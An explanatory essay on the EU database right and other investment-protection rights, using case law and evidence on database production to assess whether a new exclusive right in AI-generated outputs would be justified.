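# What the record of investment-protection rights predicts about property in AI outputs

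## Rights that protect investment, and the question of AI outputs

An investment-protection right is an exclusive right that the law grants because someone spent money or effort on a thing, whether or not the result is creative. Record companies hold such a right in their sound recordings, and broadcasters in their broadcasts. Since 1996, anyone based in the European Union who invests substantially in a database has had the right to stop others from taking substantial parts of it. This is called the database right or the sui generis right. In 2019, EU press publishers gained a right over online uses of their publications. Lawyers call the rights of record companies, broadcasters and press publishers "related rights" because they exist alongside copyright, which belongs to authors.

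An AI system can produce text, images, sound, code or data ("AI outputs") without any person making the creative choices. In most countries, copyright doesn't protect such outputs because it requires a human author. Some interested parties want a new exclusive right to fill this gap, a proposal that COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, rejects in *Policy paper #22 against new exclusive rights for AI-generated outputs*. Because these outputs have no author whose creativity could be rewarded, the new right would have to reward investment. Lawmakers have created rights to protect investment several times before, and the results are documented.

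### Creative choices and spending

Databases show the difference most clearly, because a collection can fail the test for copyright and still qualify for an investment-protection right. EU copyright covers a work only if it is the "author's own intellectual creation", which means that someone made free and creative choices. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) gives the example of a selection of the best restaurants according to an author's taste, which copyright protects. Copyright does not protect an alphabetical list of every restaurant, however much work went into compiling it, because such a list leaves no room for creative choice.

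European countries used to set different standards for copyright in collections. Before 1996 the United Kingdom and Ireland applied a "sweat of the brow" standard, under which labour, effort and resources were enough, while France and the Netherlands looked for the imprint of a personality. The EU adopted the creative standard for copyright and created the database right for collections that met only the "sweat of the brow" standard.

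Sound recordings do not have to be creative to be protected. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *AI music outputs challenges to the copyright legal framework part II* (2022), the only condition is that somebody has recorded sounds. Recorded traffic noise qualifies, as does recorded music made with the help of an AI system, but a continuous AI stream that nobody records does not. A broadcaster's right likewise exists whether or not any other right covers the programme.

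A right with no creative test can cover very small fragments. In 1997 Moses Pelham and Martin Haas released a song built on a loop of about two seconds of rhythm, which they had copied from a 1977 recording by the group Kraftwerk. Two members of Kraftwerk sued as producers of the recording. In *Pelham and Others* (2019) the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a record producer can in principle forbid the copying of even a very short sample, unless the new user has made it unrecognisable to the ear. The Court reasoned that the right exists to protect the producer's investment, and that a sample nobody can recognise does not threaten the producer's return. Copyright leaves a fragment free if nothing in it is creative, but a right that rewards spending has no such built-in limit, because every second of a recording cost something to make. Whoever drafts such a right therefore has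 to write the limits into it.

### The case for a right, and its price

The usual argument for rewarding investment is economic. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes 2025), a volume by economists whom the US Copyright Office convened, sets it out for creative works, and the same reasoning applies to information generally. The first maker pays a high fixed cost, and a copier pays almost none of it. Without a law, little keeps the copier out of the market, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of making another copy, which for a digital product is about zero. The first maker then never recovers the fixed cost, and a firm that foresees this does not start. Economists call the copier's conduct free-riding. An exclusive right stops it and lets the price stay above the cost of copying, giving the first maker a prospect of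 recovering the fixed cost.

Some of these steps can fail, because copying is not always cheap or fast. *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel, 2024) cites survey evidence from 1981 that imitating an existing invention cost about two-thirds as much as developing it. Lutes notes that the outcome depends on how quickly copies drive the price down. A firm that has sold to most of its customers before the first copy appears may need no right.

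The argument is stronger for bringing something to market than for thinking of it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that people write novels they never publish and tinker with inventions in their garages, and they do so without the prospect of any right. Filming a script or testing a drug is different because it costs a lot and a copier could take the result. A 2006 EU directive, which the Court quoted in the Kraftwerk case, called the investments in recordings and films "especially high and risky". Because of that risk, a large profit on one recording does not show that the right was too generous, since the investor may have lost money on nine others.

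Exclusive rights also do harm. Some buyers value the product at more than it costs to copy but less than the owner charges, so they go without. Follow-on innovation (new research or products that build on earlier material) also gets harder, because the next maker needs permission, which the owner may refuse or which may cost more to negotiate than the use is worth. Abramowicz (2012), in *A New Uneasy Case for Copyright*, treats a 1970 article by Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, as the canonical statement of what society would gain without copyright: lower prices, wider distribution and fewer transaction costs. In that article, *The Uneasy Case for Copyright*, Breyer (1970) could not conclude from the evidence that copyright should be abolished, but he argued that extending it was unnecessary and would do harm. These positions are consistent, because the same weak evidence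 may justify neither abolishing an existing right nor adding a new one.

Suppose, for example, that a database costs €1m to build and that its producer would earn €1.5m from it with an exclusive right. The effect of the right depends on what the producer would earn without it. If copying would cut earnings to €0.6m, the producer would lose €0.4m without the right and so would not build the database. With the right, it would make a profit of €0.5m and would build it. The high price hurts nobody in this case, because without the right there would be no database.

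Now suppose that copiers are slow, or that customers pay for daily updates which a copy lacks, so that the producer would still earn €1.1m before copies cut into its sales. It would then build the database even without the right, and make a profit of €0.1m. Granting the right would raise its earnings by €0.4m without adding any entries to the database. The extra money would come from customers who pay more and from rivals who lose sales, and some customers would stop buying.

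In general, write C for the cost, N for expected earnings with no right and W for expected earnings with one. The right brings a database into being only when

N < C ≤ W.

If N is at least C, the database exists anyway. If W is below C, nobody builds it even with the right. The extra production in the band between is the incentive effect, and the economic case rests entirely on it. According to a study for the European Parliament (2025), the economic purpose of copyright is to encourage future creation, and insuring the revenue of works that already exist is no part of it. The same must hold for a right that rewards spending. (Someone may still feel that a firm deserves to keep what it paid for. That is a claim about fairness, and production figures cannot settle it.)

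Lawmakers cannot observe N, so the law grants the right to everyone whose investment is large enough. The public therefore pays the higher price on all protected databases to get the ones that depended on protection. The European Commission records that some experts wanted to protect only producers who could show that they would not have invested otherwise, but the EU has not adopted the idea. A right can also be too strong even inside the band. With earnings of €1.5m, the producer in the example gets €500,000 more than it needed, and a shorter or narrower right might have been enough.

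### Two questions for every case

Any investment-protection right therefore raises two questions: whether it increased production beyond what would have happened anyway, and whether it gave established firms more power over their rivals. The EU's lawmakers considered both in 1996. They wanted the database right to stimulate investment, and they required the Commission to check periodically whether it was interfering with free competition.

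Counting products before and after the right began does not settle much about what would have been made anyway, because costs and technology change at the same time. De Rassenfosse and colleagues' account of digitisation shows the problem. Piracy cut deeply into music revenue after the internet arrived, yet the numbers of new songs, books, films and television programmes rose sharply. Someone who only counted songs would have concluded that piracy was good for music, but output rose because costs fell. Bringing an album to market had once cost roughly a million dollars, and now a musician could record on a phone. In the terms of the earlier example, N fell, but C fell further.

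Better evidence comes from comparing a country that has the right with a similar one that doesn't, a protected product with a similar kind that the right leaves out, or the same product just before and just after a court changed the rule. Cost and sales figures would help most, since they bear directly on N and C, but firms rarely publish them. Surveys that ask producers whether the right changed a decision to invest are much more useful than surveys that ask owners whether they like having it. Databases are difficult even to count, because nobody has to register them. The European Commission used a published directory instead, which it admitted was limited as evidence.

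Evidence of entrenchment includes market shares, the number of new entrants, prices after the grant, refusals to license, and lawsuits by established firms against newcomers. How much a right hinders a rival depends heavily on whether the rival could get the same material elsewhere. A rival can spend time and money recompiling a list that anyone could compile, but a right over sole-source data, which only one holder can supply, can shut the rival out. The evidence is hard to interpret because the statistics don't count firms that never entered. Owners also exclude rivals by contract and by technical locks, so a closed market does not prove that the right closed it.

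A right may both encourage new products and reduce competition, and then someone has to weigh one effect against the other. More often the evidence is thin, and much depends on who has the burden of proof. Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, puts it on those who want protection for AI outputs, arguing that the public domain is the default and copyright the exception. De Rassenfosse and colleagues are wary of refusing protection altogether, because they doubt that its benefits never outweigh its drawbacks and expect that a flat ban would lead people to hide the machine's part in their work. Their objection to a total ban is fair, but it falls well short of justifying a general right. An effective right makes access more expensive even where the product would have existed without it, and it adds new products only in the band between N and W. Thin evidence should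 therefore count against creating a new right.

### Who would own an AI output

Applying these questions to AI requires knowing whose investment is at stake. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, divide the market into five layers: specialised chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) and applications. The parties that matter for ownership of outputs are the model developer, which trains the model; the application maker, which builds a product on it; and the user, who types the request. If a user asks a legal-drafting service for a lease, and the service passes the request to a model that another company trained and runs, all three have some claim to have produced the lease.

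The legal literature is mostly about who counts as the author of an AI output. Elmahjub sorts the answers into four: the human who uses the AI as a tool, the AI itself with a legal stand-in to hold the title, whoever made the arrangements (typically the user), or nobody. An investment-protection right would instead depend on who paid, which changes the relative strength of the claims.

The user usually pays very little, and when C is a few cents, N will hardly ever fall below it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues accept that people need no incentive to use a machine that costs almost nothing to run. A user who spends days choosing and reworking the material has probably made an AI-assisted work, to which ordinary copyright applies. The application maker can have real costs in software, specialist data and checking. If it generates a large dataset for sale, it is in much the same position as the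 database producer with the €1m bill.

The developer spends by far the most, but it typically sells access to the model. A right in the outputs would help it only indirectly, by making customers willing to pay more for that access. De Rassenfosse and colleagues take this possibility seriously because outputs that anyone may copy could be hard to sell, which would weaken the incentive to build the model. They add that charging for access may already bring in enough revenue. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, writing in the volume that Lutes edited, say it is largely unstudied whether fixed costs are still hard enough to recover for AI-generated works that protection is justified.

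AI models learn from the work of human creators. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a 2025 economic model by Yang and Zhang in which the rules on training data and the rules on protecting outputs jointly affect how much new material people supply and how much firms invest in the quality of AI models. A right in outputs could therefore raise one and lower the other.

The danger of entrenchment also depends on who owns the rights. Rights spread across millions of users give none of them much power, but a developer that owned everything its model produced would have a great deal. Gambacorta and Shreeti count over 300 foundation models but only a handful of firms behind them. The markets for chips and cloud computing are even more concentrated. On figures from around 2024, Nvidia holds over 90% of the market for specialised AI chips, and three companies hold nearly three-quarters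 of the cloud computing market. Large technology companies also supplied 67% of the funding for generative AI start-ups in 2023. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found large US firms at work in every layer of the AI supply chain, according to Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*. A company that both trains the model and runs the application could use its terms of service to require users to sign over whatever right the law had given them.

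## What the EU database right protects

The EU designed its database right when a database usually meant a CD-ROM or a subscription service, and when the United States was far ahead in making them. According to the European Commission, when it proposed the law in 1992, the European market accounted for 15% of commercial CD-ROM titles and the US market for 56%. Sganga's *Sui Generis Protection of Non-creative Databases* cites 1990 figures that place half of Europe's online database services in the United Kingdom, which had a "sweat of the brow" standard. Sweden, Denmark and Finland had special protection for catalogues, and protection elsewhere on the continent was uncertain. The Commission thought that producers in countries with stronger protection had an advantage, and it wanted the same rules in every member state so that databases could be sold freely across borders.

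The British example was weaker evidence than it seemed. In 1991 the US Supreme Court refused copyright to a telephone directory because nothing in it was creative, so the United States, which Europe wanted to catch up with, had just rejected the rule that supposedly explained Britain's success. The ruling tightened the American standard, so the American lead doesn't refute the theory either. Even so, the EU's lawmakers wrote in the preamble to *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996), which created the right, that investment in modern information systems "will not take place within the Community" without stable and uniform protection. In the terms of the earlier example, they assumed that N was below C across the whole sector.

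In 1992 the Commission proposed a right against "unfair" extraction from electronic databases, with compulsory licences that would oblige owners to let others use the material on set terms. Sganga recounts how the European Parliament replaced "unfair" with "unauthorized", so that a maker no longer had to show bad behaviour. The Council of national ministers then argued for two years, added paper databases and removed the compulsory licences. These changes turned a rule against unfair conduct into something close to a property right. *Database Protection* describes the outcome as a compromise in which Britain and Ireland accepted a stricter test for copyright and their database makers got the new right as compensation.

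### What qualifies, and what the maker can forbid

Under the Directive, a database is a collection of "independent works, data or other materials" arranged by some system or method so that a user can access each item separately. An item is "independent" if it keeps its value when someone takes it out of the collection, as a line in a telephone directory does but a scene from a film generally doesn't. A football fixture also qualifies, according to a case summary from the legal research service Lexploria, because an interested reader can learn something useful from the combination of date, time and two teams. Courts have also accepted maps and flight websites, so the definition excludes little.

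The investment requirement excludes more. The maker must show a substantial investment in at least one of obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The investment can be money, time or effort. The maker is whoever takes the initiative and the risk of investing, so a subcontractor who types in the entries for a fee does not qualify.

A maker who qualifies can forbid "extraction", which means transferring all or a substantial part of the contents to another medium, and "re-utilisation", which means making all or a substantial part available to the public. Rearranging the copied entries is no defence. A part can be substantial because of its volume, and national courts have set the threshold anywhere between 20% and 50% of the database. A part can also be substantial because the maker invested heavily in it. Its commercial value to the copier is irrelevant. Smaller takings are allowed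 unless someone repeats them systematically in a way that harms the maker's legitimate interests. Since the European Court of Justice's *CV-Online Latvia* (2021), the maker must also show that the taking puts the recovery of its investment at risk.

Lawmakers specified that the database right creates no new right in the facts themselves. Someone who gathers the same facts from the original sources extracts nothing from the database and needs no permission. This isn't possible when the database's maker is the only source of the data.

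The Directive's exceptions are narrow, and each country can choose whether to adopt them. A country may let lawful users copy a substantial part of a database for private purposes, but only if the database is non-electronic. It may let them extract material for non-commercial teaching or research, but not republish it, and it may allow uses for public security or legal proceedings. Anyone who lawfully uses a published database can take insubstantial parts for any purpose, and a contract cannot remove that freedom. In 2019 the EU added exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Owners can opt out of the general exception but not the one for scientific research.

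Protection lasts fifteen years, counted from the January after the maker completes the database. A database finished in March 2010 loses its protection at the start of 2026, but if the maker first publishes it in 2020, a new fifteen-year term starts the following January and ends at the start of 2036. Any substantial change that amounts to a substantial new investment gives the resulting database its own fifteen years, and a thorough check of the existing entries can be enough. A database that its maker constantly updates may therefore never lose protection. Users and public interest groups have criticised this, while producers have defended it.

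The right belongs only to makers with ties to the EU. An individual must be a citizen of a member state or live in the EU. A company must be formed under a member state's law and have its registered office, central administration or main place of business in the EU. If it has only its registered office there, it must also have a continuing link to a member state's economy. The EU can extend the right to makers elsewhere by agreement, but the European Parliament and Council intended this only for countries that offer comparable protection in return. They hoped that other countries would copy the right, and the Commission proposed an international treaty on it, but the negotiations did not produce one.

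### Four sports cases

The Directive left open whether a firm could count what it spent producing data toward the substantial investment required for protection. This mattered because many databases are by-products of a firm's main activity. The Court of Justice answered the question in four judgments on 9 November 2004, all about sport and betting.

Fixtures Marketing sold licences outside the United Kingdom for the English and Scottish football fixtures, about 2,000 matches a season, and had sued pools companies in Finland, Sweden and Greece that used the fixtures without a licence. In the fourth case, the British Horseracing Board, the sport's governing body, had sued the bookmaker William Hill for showing the runners in each race on its website. William Hill had taken this information from newspapers and from a subscription service that drew on the Board's database.

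The Court held that investment in "obtaining" covers the resources a maker uses to find and collect existing materials, but not those used to create the materials. Likewise, investment in verification covers checking the accuracy of the collected materials, but not checks made while creating them. The Court reasoned that the right's purpose is to promote systems for storing and processing existing information.

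A firm that creates its own data can still qualify for the right if it makes a separate substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting them. The football leagues could not show such an investment. As the Court explained in its summary, *Neither the obtaining, verification nor presentation of the contents* (2004), the leagues decide who plays whom, so they don't have to look for the fixtures or make much effort to check them. Presenting the fixtures as a list is part of creating them.

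This rule makes economic sense because a league must draw up fixtures to play, so it would draw them up with or without a right in the list. The Commission later observed that leagues and racing authorities had continued to do so. Courts cannot observe N, but they can ask whether a database was a by-product, and for by-products N usually exceeds C. Under the rule, the database right also leaves much sole-source data open to competitors. But the rule is a rough substitute for observing N, because a firm that generates data purely to sell them fails the test just as a football league does, even if it would never have generated them without protection.

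### The racing list, step by step

The Board's database held details of over a million horses, took in about 800,000 new or changed records a year, and cost about £4m a year to run, with some 80 staff. The case went back to the Court of Appeal, the English court that had referred it, which decided in *British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2005) whether any of that spending counted towards the list of runners.

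The list began with owners telephoning to enter horses for a race. An operator typed in the details of each entry, and a colleague checked them against a recording of the call. A computer then tested whether the horse was eligible, and this test removed fewer than 1% of entries. Nearer the day, the owner confirmed, or "declared", the horse. If too many horses were left, the race was split or some horses were removed under fixed rules. The Board published the final list at about noon on the day before the race.

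The Board's barrister argued that nearly all of this was collecting, because the owners' intentions existed before the Board wrote them down and the checks were mechanical. The compiler of a directory of plumbers in Ealing also needs rules about who is a plumber and where Ealing ends, but does not create the plumbers by applying them.

The argument is good, but the judges rejected it. Lord Justice Jacob thought that the Court of Justice had looked at the published list as a whole rather than at the steps that led to it. The Board's approval turns a list of horses whose owners would like them to run into a list of official runners, which nobody else could produce by telephoning the same owners. On this reading, the telephone calls and checks are all part of creating the list, so none of the money spent on them counts. Lord Justice Pill reached the same result but said he had difficulty with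 how the Court of Justice had used the word "create". Lord Justice Clarke had leaned towards the Board in 2001 and changed his mind only because of the European ruling.

Under Jacob's reasoning, the test is close to whether anybody else could have compiled the same thing. The Board's accounts also suggest that licence fees did not sustain the database. Outside users paid £1.2m a year, less than a third of its running cost, and the Board presumably covered the rest because it could not organise racing without the records. William Hill won at the Court of Justice because the small part it took reflected no separate investment. Nobody had disputed there that the database as a whole qualified for protection, and the ruling did not remove that protection.

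### A low threshold and a blurred line

A small investment can qualify for protection if it is of the right kind. The Directive's preamble suggests only that an ordinary compilation of musical recordings on a CD involves too little. The Commission reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted €4,000 as a substantial investment, and that a court in Rome accepted the work of entering 4,000 records and then revising and standardising them. Some database makers have asked the EU to delete the word "substantial". Dutch courts are stricter about the kind of investment, and want evidence that the money went into building the database rather than creating the data.

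The €4,000 case concerned a website where patients rated dentists. According to the German court's official summary, reproduced by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, investment in obtaining and presenting data includes the cost of software that captures and displays what outsiders type in, and the cost of checking whether their entries are suitable. This is hard to reconcile with the racing case, where outsiders also supplied the information and the Board also checked it. The best explanation is that a rating is complete when the patient submits it, whereas a horse becomes an official runner only when the Board accepts it.

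The same court had dealt with machine-recorded data earlier in 2010, in *Autobahnmaut*. The company that collects Germany's motorway toll for lorries objected when a fuel-card firm let its customers look up their toll data before the bill arrived. The court held that the company had obtained the number plates, dates and distances driven, because these exist whether or not anyone records them. The cost of its roadside terminals and on-board devices therefore counted towards the investment the right requires. But it had created the toll amounts, because they did not exist until it calculated them.

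The fuel-card firm also argued from the purpose of the right. The German state paid the toll company to build and run the system, so the firm said this payment was the company's incentive and the right added none. The court replied that the right survives even when the maker has recovered its whole investment, and that it doesn't depend on any plan to sell the data. That may be correct as law, but the economic effect is that a maker can hold the right in a database that would have existed anyway, provided its spending was on obtaining data and not on creating it.

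Live sports data is protected for a similar reason. The Commission describes a 2013 English case in which the football leagues kept a right in data about goals, passes and fouls because they had paid people to record these events as they happened. The same leagues had no right in the fixture list, because they had created the fixtures themselves, whereas goals happen whether or not anyone records them. This distinction is harder to apply to sensors, since a room has a temperature before anyone measures it, but the instrument produces the reading. When the Commission wrote in 2018, the Court of Justice had still not ruled on whether recording counts as obtaining. The EU has since dealt with data from connected devices separately, in its Data Act.

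### A dataset written by an AI model

None of these courts considered an AI-written dataset, but their reasoning gives a fairly clear starting point. Suppose a company has a language model write 100,000 customer complaints, each with a suitable reply, and sells them as training data for chatbots. The dataset is very likely a database, because each pair is useful alone and a buyer can retrieve any of them individually. A single AI-written story or picture would not qualify, since it is not a collection. The right does not require a human author, because it goes to whoever took the initiative and the risk.

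The complaints did not exist until the model wrote them, so the computing time, the work on the instructions and any share of the cost of building the model all went into creating data. The database right does not count that as investment. The company is in the same position as the football leagues, although, unlike them, it created its data to sell.

Checking the data could qualify the dataset for protection, depending on when it is done. If staff throw out bad pairs before adding the rest to the dataset, their work resembles the Board's eligibility checks and belongs to creation. If they correct errors in the finished dataset, or label and index it so that buyers can search it, they are arguably verifying and presenting its contents. The work and the pay might be much the same in either case, so a well-advised company would do the work afterwards. With a threshold of a few thousand euros,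 it would not have to do much. A rival who then copied the entire dataset would be taking all of a protected database, including the text, even though creating that text did not count towards protection. A strict court could still refuse protection by treating the checks as inseparable from writing the text, just as the Court of Justice treated presenting the fixture lists as inseparable from creating them.

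A company that uses someone else's model has a weak argument that it only obtains the model's output, as the dentist website obtained patients' ratings. Patients decide for themselves what to write, while the model writes what the company asks for. A firm that finds AI-generated pictures already posted online and catalogues them has a much better argument, because to that firm the pictures are existing materials, whoever or whatever made them.

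AI can also do the collecting. If a model reads 50,000 court judgments and records the damages awarded in each, the sums already existed, so the cost of running the model should count as investment in obtaining data under the reasoning in the motorway case. Any sums that the model invented by mistake would be created data. The present right can therefore cover a dataset that a machine compiled without human help, but it may not protect one that a machine wrote, even if that one was far more expensive to produce.

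A claim can fail on the maker's nationality alone. A dataset that an American company generates and checks in the United States has no database right in the EU, unless a company based in the EU took the initiative and the risk of investing in it.

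## Whether the database right raised database production

In the preamble to the Directive, the EU's lawmakers justified the database right by predicting that investment in modern information systems would not take place in Europe without it. *Protection for databases* (2007), Beunen's doctoral thesis on the Directive and its effects, found that nobody produced conclusive evidence for this during the drafting. Once the right was in force, the EU told other countries that it had worked. In November 2002, the EU and its member states reported to WIPO that Europe's CD-ROM and online markets had grown "at enormous rates" since the Directive. They gave no figures then or in their 2003 and 2004 submissions.

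Nearly all the available figures on database production came from the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial catalogue of databases and the firms that make and sell them, with industry statistics going back to the 1970s. An American lawyer used it in 2001 to look for an effect of the right, and the European Commission used it in 2005 and again in 2018. The three studies agree, but any fault in the directory affects them all, so their agreement is less convincing than it would be if they had used separate data.

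### A burst in 1998

The lawyer, Stephen Maurer, was advising Industry Canada, a government department, on whether to follow Europe. *Database Protection and Academic Research* (Onsrud, 2001) describes his study. Maurer tracked 1,164 database providers from 1993 to 2001 in Britain, France and Germany, where the right took effect in 1998, and in the United States and Canada, which had no such right. He also interviewed scholars, officials, practising lawyers and business executives who knew the Directive firsthand.

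He found that database production and the number of firms entering the industry both jumped when the new laws arrived. Neither jump was repeated, and from 1999 growth returned to its earlier rate. The jump in new firms appeared in all three European countries but not in the United States.

This is the best evidence that the right raised production, because the timing fits and Maurer could compare against countries that lacked the right. But the pattern is odd for a permanent change in the law. A new right should first cause a burst of production, as firms take up a backlog of projects they had dropped because copying would have left them with a loss. New projects of the same kind should then turn up every year, so production should settle somewhat above its old rate, but Maurer found that it didn't. Perhaps few such projects remained once firms had worked through the backlog. Firms may also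 have brought forward launches they had already planned, or reacted to something else that reached Europe around 1998, such as the spread of commercial websites.

Britain is a partial test of whether stronger protection caused the burst. Its "sweat of the brow" standard had already protected more databases than its neighbours' standards did, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out in *Should Europe repeal its database law*, so British producers had less to gain from the new right than French or German ones. If stronger protection was the cause, Britain should have had a small burst or none, but new firms surged there too. This is evidence against the right as the cause, though not decisive, because the Directive also gave British firms more certain protection for what they sold in the rest of the EU.

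Accounts also differ on how much of the gain lasted. According to Onsrud, growth rates returned to their previous levels, while Beunen cites research finding that production fell back almost immediately to its level before the Directive. Suppose a country normally adds 50 databases a year but adds 200 in the year the right begins. It keeps the extra 150 if it then goes back to adding 50 a year, but none of them if the total falls back to what it would have been without the right. Maurer advised Canada to wait until the results of Europe's experiment were clearer.

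### Up by a third and down again

The Directive called for a review every three years, but the Commission published its first evaluation only in December 2005. The main counts appear in Copyright Evidence's *Commission of the European Communities (2005a)*, an entry in an online catalogue of empirical research on copyright. In 1998, when the first member states had brought the right into force, the Gale directory listed 3,092 databases from the EU. By 2001, when all fifteen had done so, it listed almost a third more, 4,085. By 2004 the number had fallen to 3,095, three more than in 1998.

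The United States did better over the second half of this period. According to the European Commission, Europe's share of the entries fell from 33% to 24% between 2002 and 2004, while the American share rose from 62% to 72%. In *Evaluation of EU rules on databases*, the digital rights group EDRi reports the evaluation's longer comparison, in which Europe produced nearly one database for every two American ones in 1996 and one for every three in 2004. The 2002 shares give almost the same ratio as in 1996, so Europe's production relative to America's held roughly steady for six years, during which the right came into force, and the whole decline came in the next two.

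The Commission concluded that the economic impact of the right on database production was "unproven". Elsewhere in the evaluation, it wrote that in the EU the right "appears to have had the opposite effect" to growth. The figures do not support the stronger statement. If the right had discouraged production, the decline should have begun in the countries that adopted it first, and the total probably would not have risen by a third before falling.

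The dot-com crash alone doesn't seem to explain the fall after 2001. It could account for failing publishers in Europe, but the American industry went through the same crash and its share rose. Something particular to Europe seems to have happened, and the law is only one possible cause. Mergers could be another, because when a publisher buys a competitor and combines their products, two directory entries become one even though customers can still look up everything they could before. An American directory may also have kept closer track of American databases.

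A better test would have compared member states that brought the right into force early with those that did so later, since the dates ranged from 1998 to 2001. The evaluation's headline figures instead combine all fifteen countries. This also hides any difference between Britain and the newly protected countries. Britain had about half of Europe's online database services in the early 1990s. If it still had half of the databases in 1998, and the right raised production by 20% everywhere else but not at all in Britain, the European total would have risen by only 10%.

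### What the industry thought of it

The Commission also surveyed the European database industry online in August and September 2005 and received 101 responses. IP Updates' *EU Database Protection Directive Under Review* (2005), a post on a legal news blog, reports the results. Three-quarters knew the right existed, and 80% of those felt "protected" or "well protected" by it. About 65% thought databases had more legal protection than before the Directive, and 90% considered EU-level protection important. Most also believed the right had helped Europe catch up with the United States in investment, but they did not think it had done much for the industry's global competitiveness.

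Publishers went further in their submissions and called the right crucial to their continued success. The Commission found this "somewhat at odds" with the success of American publishers, who had no such right, but accepted the industry's attachment to it as a "political reality".

The enthusiasm is easy to explain without any incentive effect. The producer in the earlier example would have built its database anyway, but it would still fight hard to keep the extra €0.4m that the right brought it. The Directive even covered databases completed up to fifteen years before 1998, although it could not encourage anyone to build what already existed. The right also cannot have persuaded the quarter of respondents who had never heard of it to invest, even though they worked in the industry that the EU had meant to stimulate.

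The Commission set out four options. The EU could repeal the whole Directive, repeal the database right but keep the copyright rules, amend the right to clarify what it covered, or leave everything as it was. The Commission expected considerable resistance from the industry to either kind of repeal, and it invited comments until March 2006. The EU then left the right unchanged.

### The longer series of 2018

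The Commission hired outside researchers for its second evaluation, and they published their findings in *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* (Fisher, Chicot and colleagues, 2018). The researchers and the Commission asked producers and users for better statistics than the Gale directory's, but nobody could supply any. So the researchers extended the old series with the directory's editions up to 2013, the last year for which they had records.

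| Year | European entries | US entries for each European entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | – | about 2 |
| 1998 | 3,092 | – |
| 2001 | 4,085 | – |
| 2002 | – | 1.9 |
| 2004 | 3,095 | 3 |
| 2013 | 4,684 | 3.1 |

The European Commission describes a sharp rise in European entries from 2004 to 2008, which it attributes to publishers putting traditional databases online, and a decline from 2011 to 2013. Neither change is safe to interpret. Fisher and colleagues' comparison of Europe with the United States has no figures for 2005 to 2007. The figures up to 2004 come from the first evaluation and those from 2008 onward come from their own count, so part of the rise could be a difference in how the two teams counted. The decline also occurred in the United States and the rest of the world, and Fisher and colleagues suspect that it had to do with how Gale gathered its data.

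The rise after 2004 is weak evidence against the right. It followed the judgments in which the Court of Justice narrowed the right, which should have meant fewer databases if the right had been driving production. But the Court removed protection mainly from by-products such as fixture lists. The Gale directory mostly lists the products of firms that collect information to sell it, and these firms kept their protection, so any effect of the judgments would have been hard to see in the directory.

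The American count rose over the same period, from about 9,300 in 2004 (assuming three American entries for each European one) to 14,604 in 2013. This is an increase of some 57%, against 51% in Europe. The American industry therefore grew at much the same pace as the European one, though only Europe had the database right.

Fisher and colleagues also tried to count new databases by year, which would have measured production more closely than the number listed. But the directory gives a first year of publication for only 4.3% of its entries. Among those entries, the yearly pattern in the EU resembled the American one from 1998 to 2006, when a European effect should have appeared. The researchers could not tell whether the resemblance was real or came from Gale's efforts to collect records evenly from each region.

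The directory has other problems that better counting would not solve. One entry may be a list of a few hundred companies and another a legal archive that cost tens of millions of euros, but each adds one to the total. If the right led publishers to check their data more often or expand their coverage, customers would benefit but the number of databases would not change. The directory may also miss maps and other things that are legally databases but that most people would not call databases. Copyright also protects some of the listed databases, so their makers had another exclusive right anyway.

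### Whether it changed anyone's decision

The 2018 evaluation avoided some of these difficulties by asking producers about their own decisions. In an online survey, most database owners said that the Directive had not influenced their decision to invest in collecting or generating data, setting up the database or verifying its contents.

The Commission had asked a more general question in a separate public consultation, which drew 113 replies. Of the owners who responded, 50.8% agreed that the right encouraged investment in information systems or stimulated the production of databases. Among all respondents, including users, 41% agreed and 45% disagreed. Owners were therefore more likely to say that the right encouraged investment in general than that it had affected their own. Different respondents answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap, but the question about a firm's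 own decision is the better one. The answer to it is also harder to dismiss as lobbying, because owners who want to keep the right have an incentive to say that it mattered.

The survey has weaknesses. Fisher and colleagues warn that the sample does not represent the industry. They count 145 makers and users of databases and 92 experts among the respondents, whereas the Commission's report on the same survey counts 105 and 66. The word "most" also leaves room for an incentive effect, which would concern only the minority of projects that depend on protection. Some of the owners who reported an influence may have been describing such projects. Users listed access to databases that would not otherwise exist among the main benefits of the right, but they could hardly know whether those databases would have existed without it.

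The way owners use the right helps explain their answers. Experts told the researchers that firms generally ignore it when they write contracts and turn to it only once a dispute has begun, mostly against people they have no contract with. The right could still encourage investment, much as insurance can encourage someone to buy a house, but owners also have other protection. In the public consultation, 72% of respondents relied on contract terms always or in most cases, 58% on the database right and 58% on technical barriers such as paywalls. A firm that can make each customer sign a contract and shut out everyone else has a fairly high N, in the earlier notation, even without the database right.

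Little had changed four years later. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment* (2022) found that the right still had limited practical relevance and that contracts usually took precedence over its rules. Tangible evidence was so scarce that the study assessed possible reforms mainly from published research and the opinions of survey respondents and interviewees.

### The United States after *Feist*

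American database producers lost protection in 1991, seven years before their European competitors gained it, when the US Supreme Court decided *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, had refused to license its directory listings to Feist, which copied them anyway for a larger regional directory. Before the ruling, some American courts had treated the labour of compiling such a list as enough for copyright. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard.

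Congress considered several bills to restore the lost protection with a new kind of right. The first followed within weeks of the European Directive, which offered protection to American firms only if the United States offered something comparable. The last was the Database and Collections of Information Misappropriation Act, which failed in the Congress of 2003–2004. According to the European Commission, American lawmakers were concerned about creating an indirect property right in data and thought existing law protected databases well enough.

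After *Feist*, the United States increased its lead over Europe, and by 2013 it had more than three times as many entries in the directory. If producers needed an exclusive right to invest, the decision should have damaged the American industry. Its continued lead comes close to refuting the preamble's claim that investment would not take place without such a right. Beunen calls the American experience strong evidence against that claim and suggests that economic motives may do more for a database industry than legal protection does.

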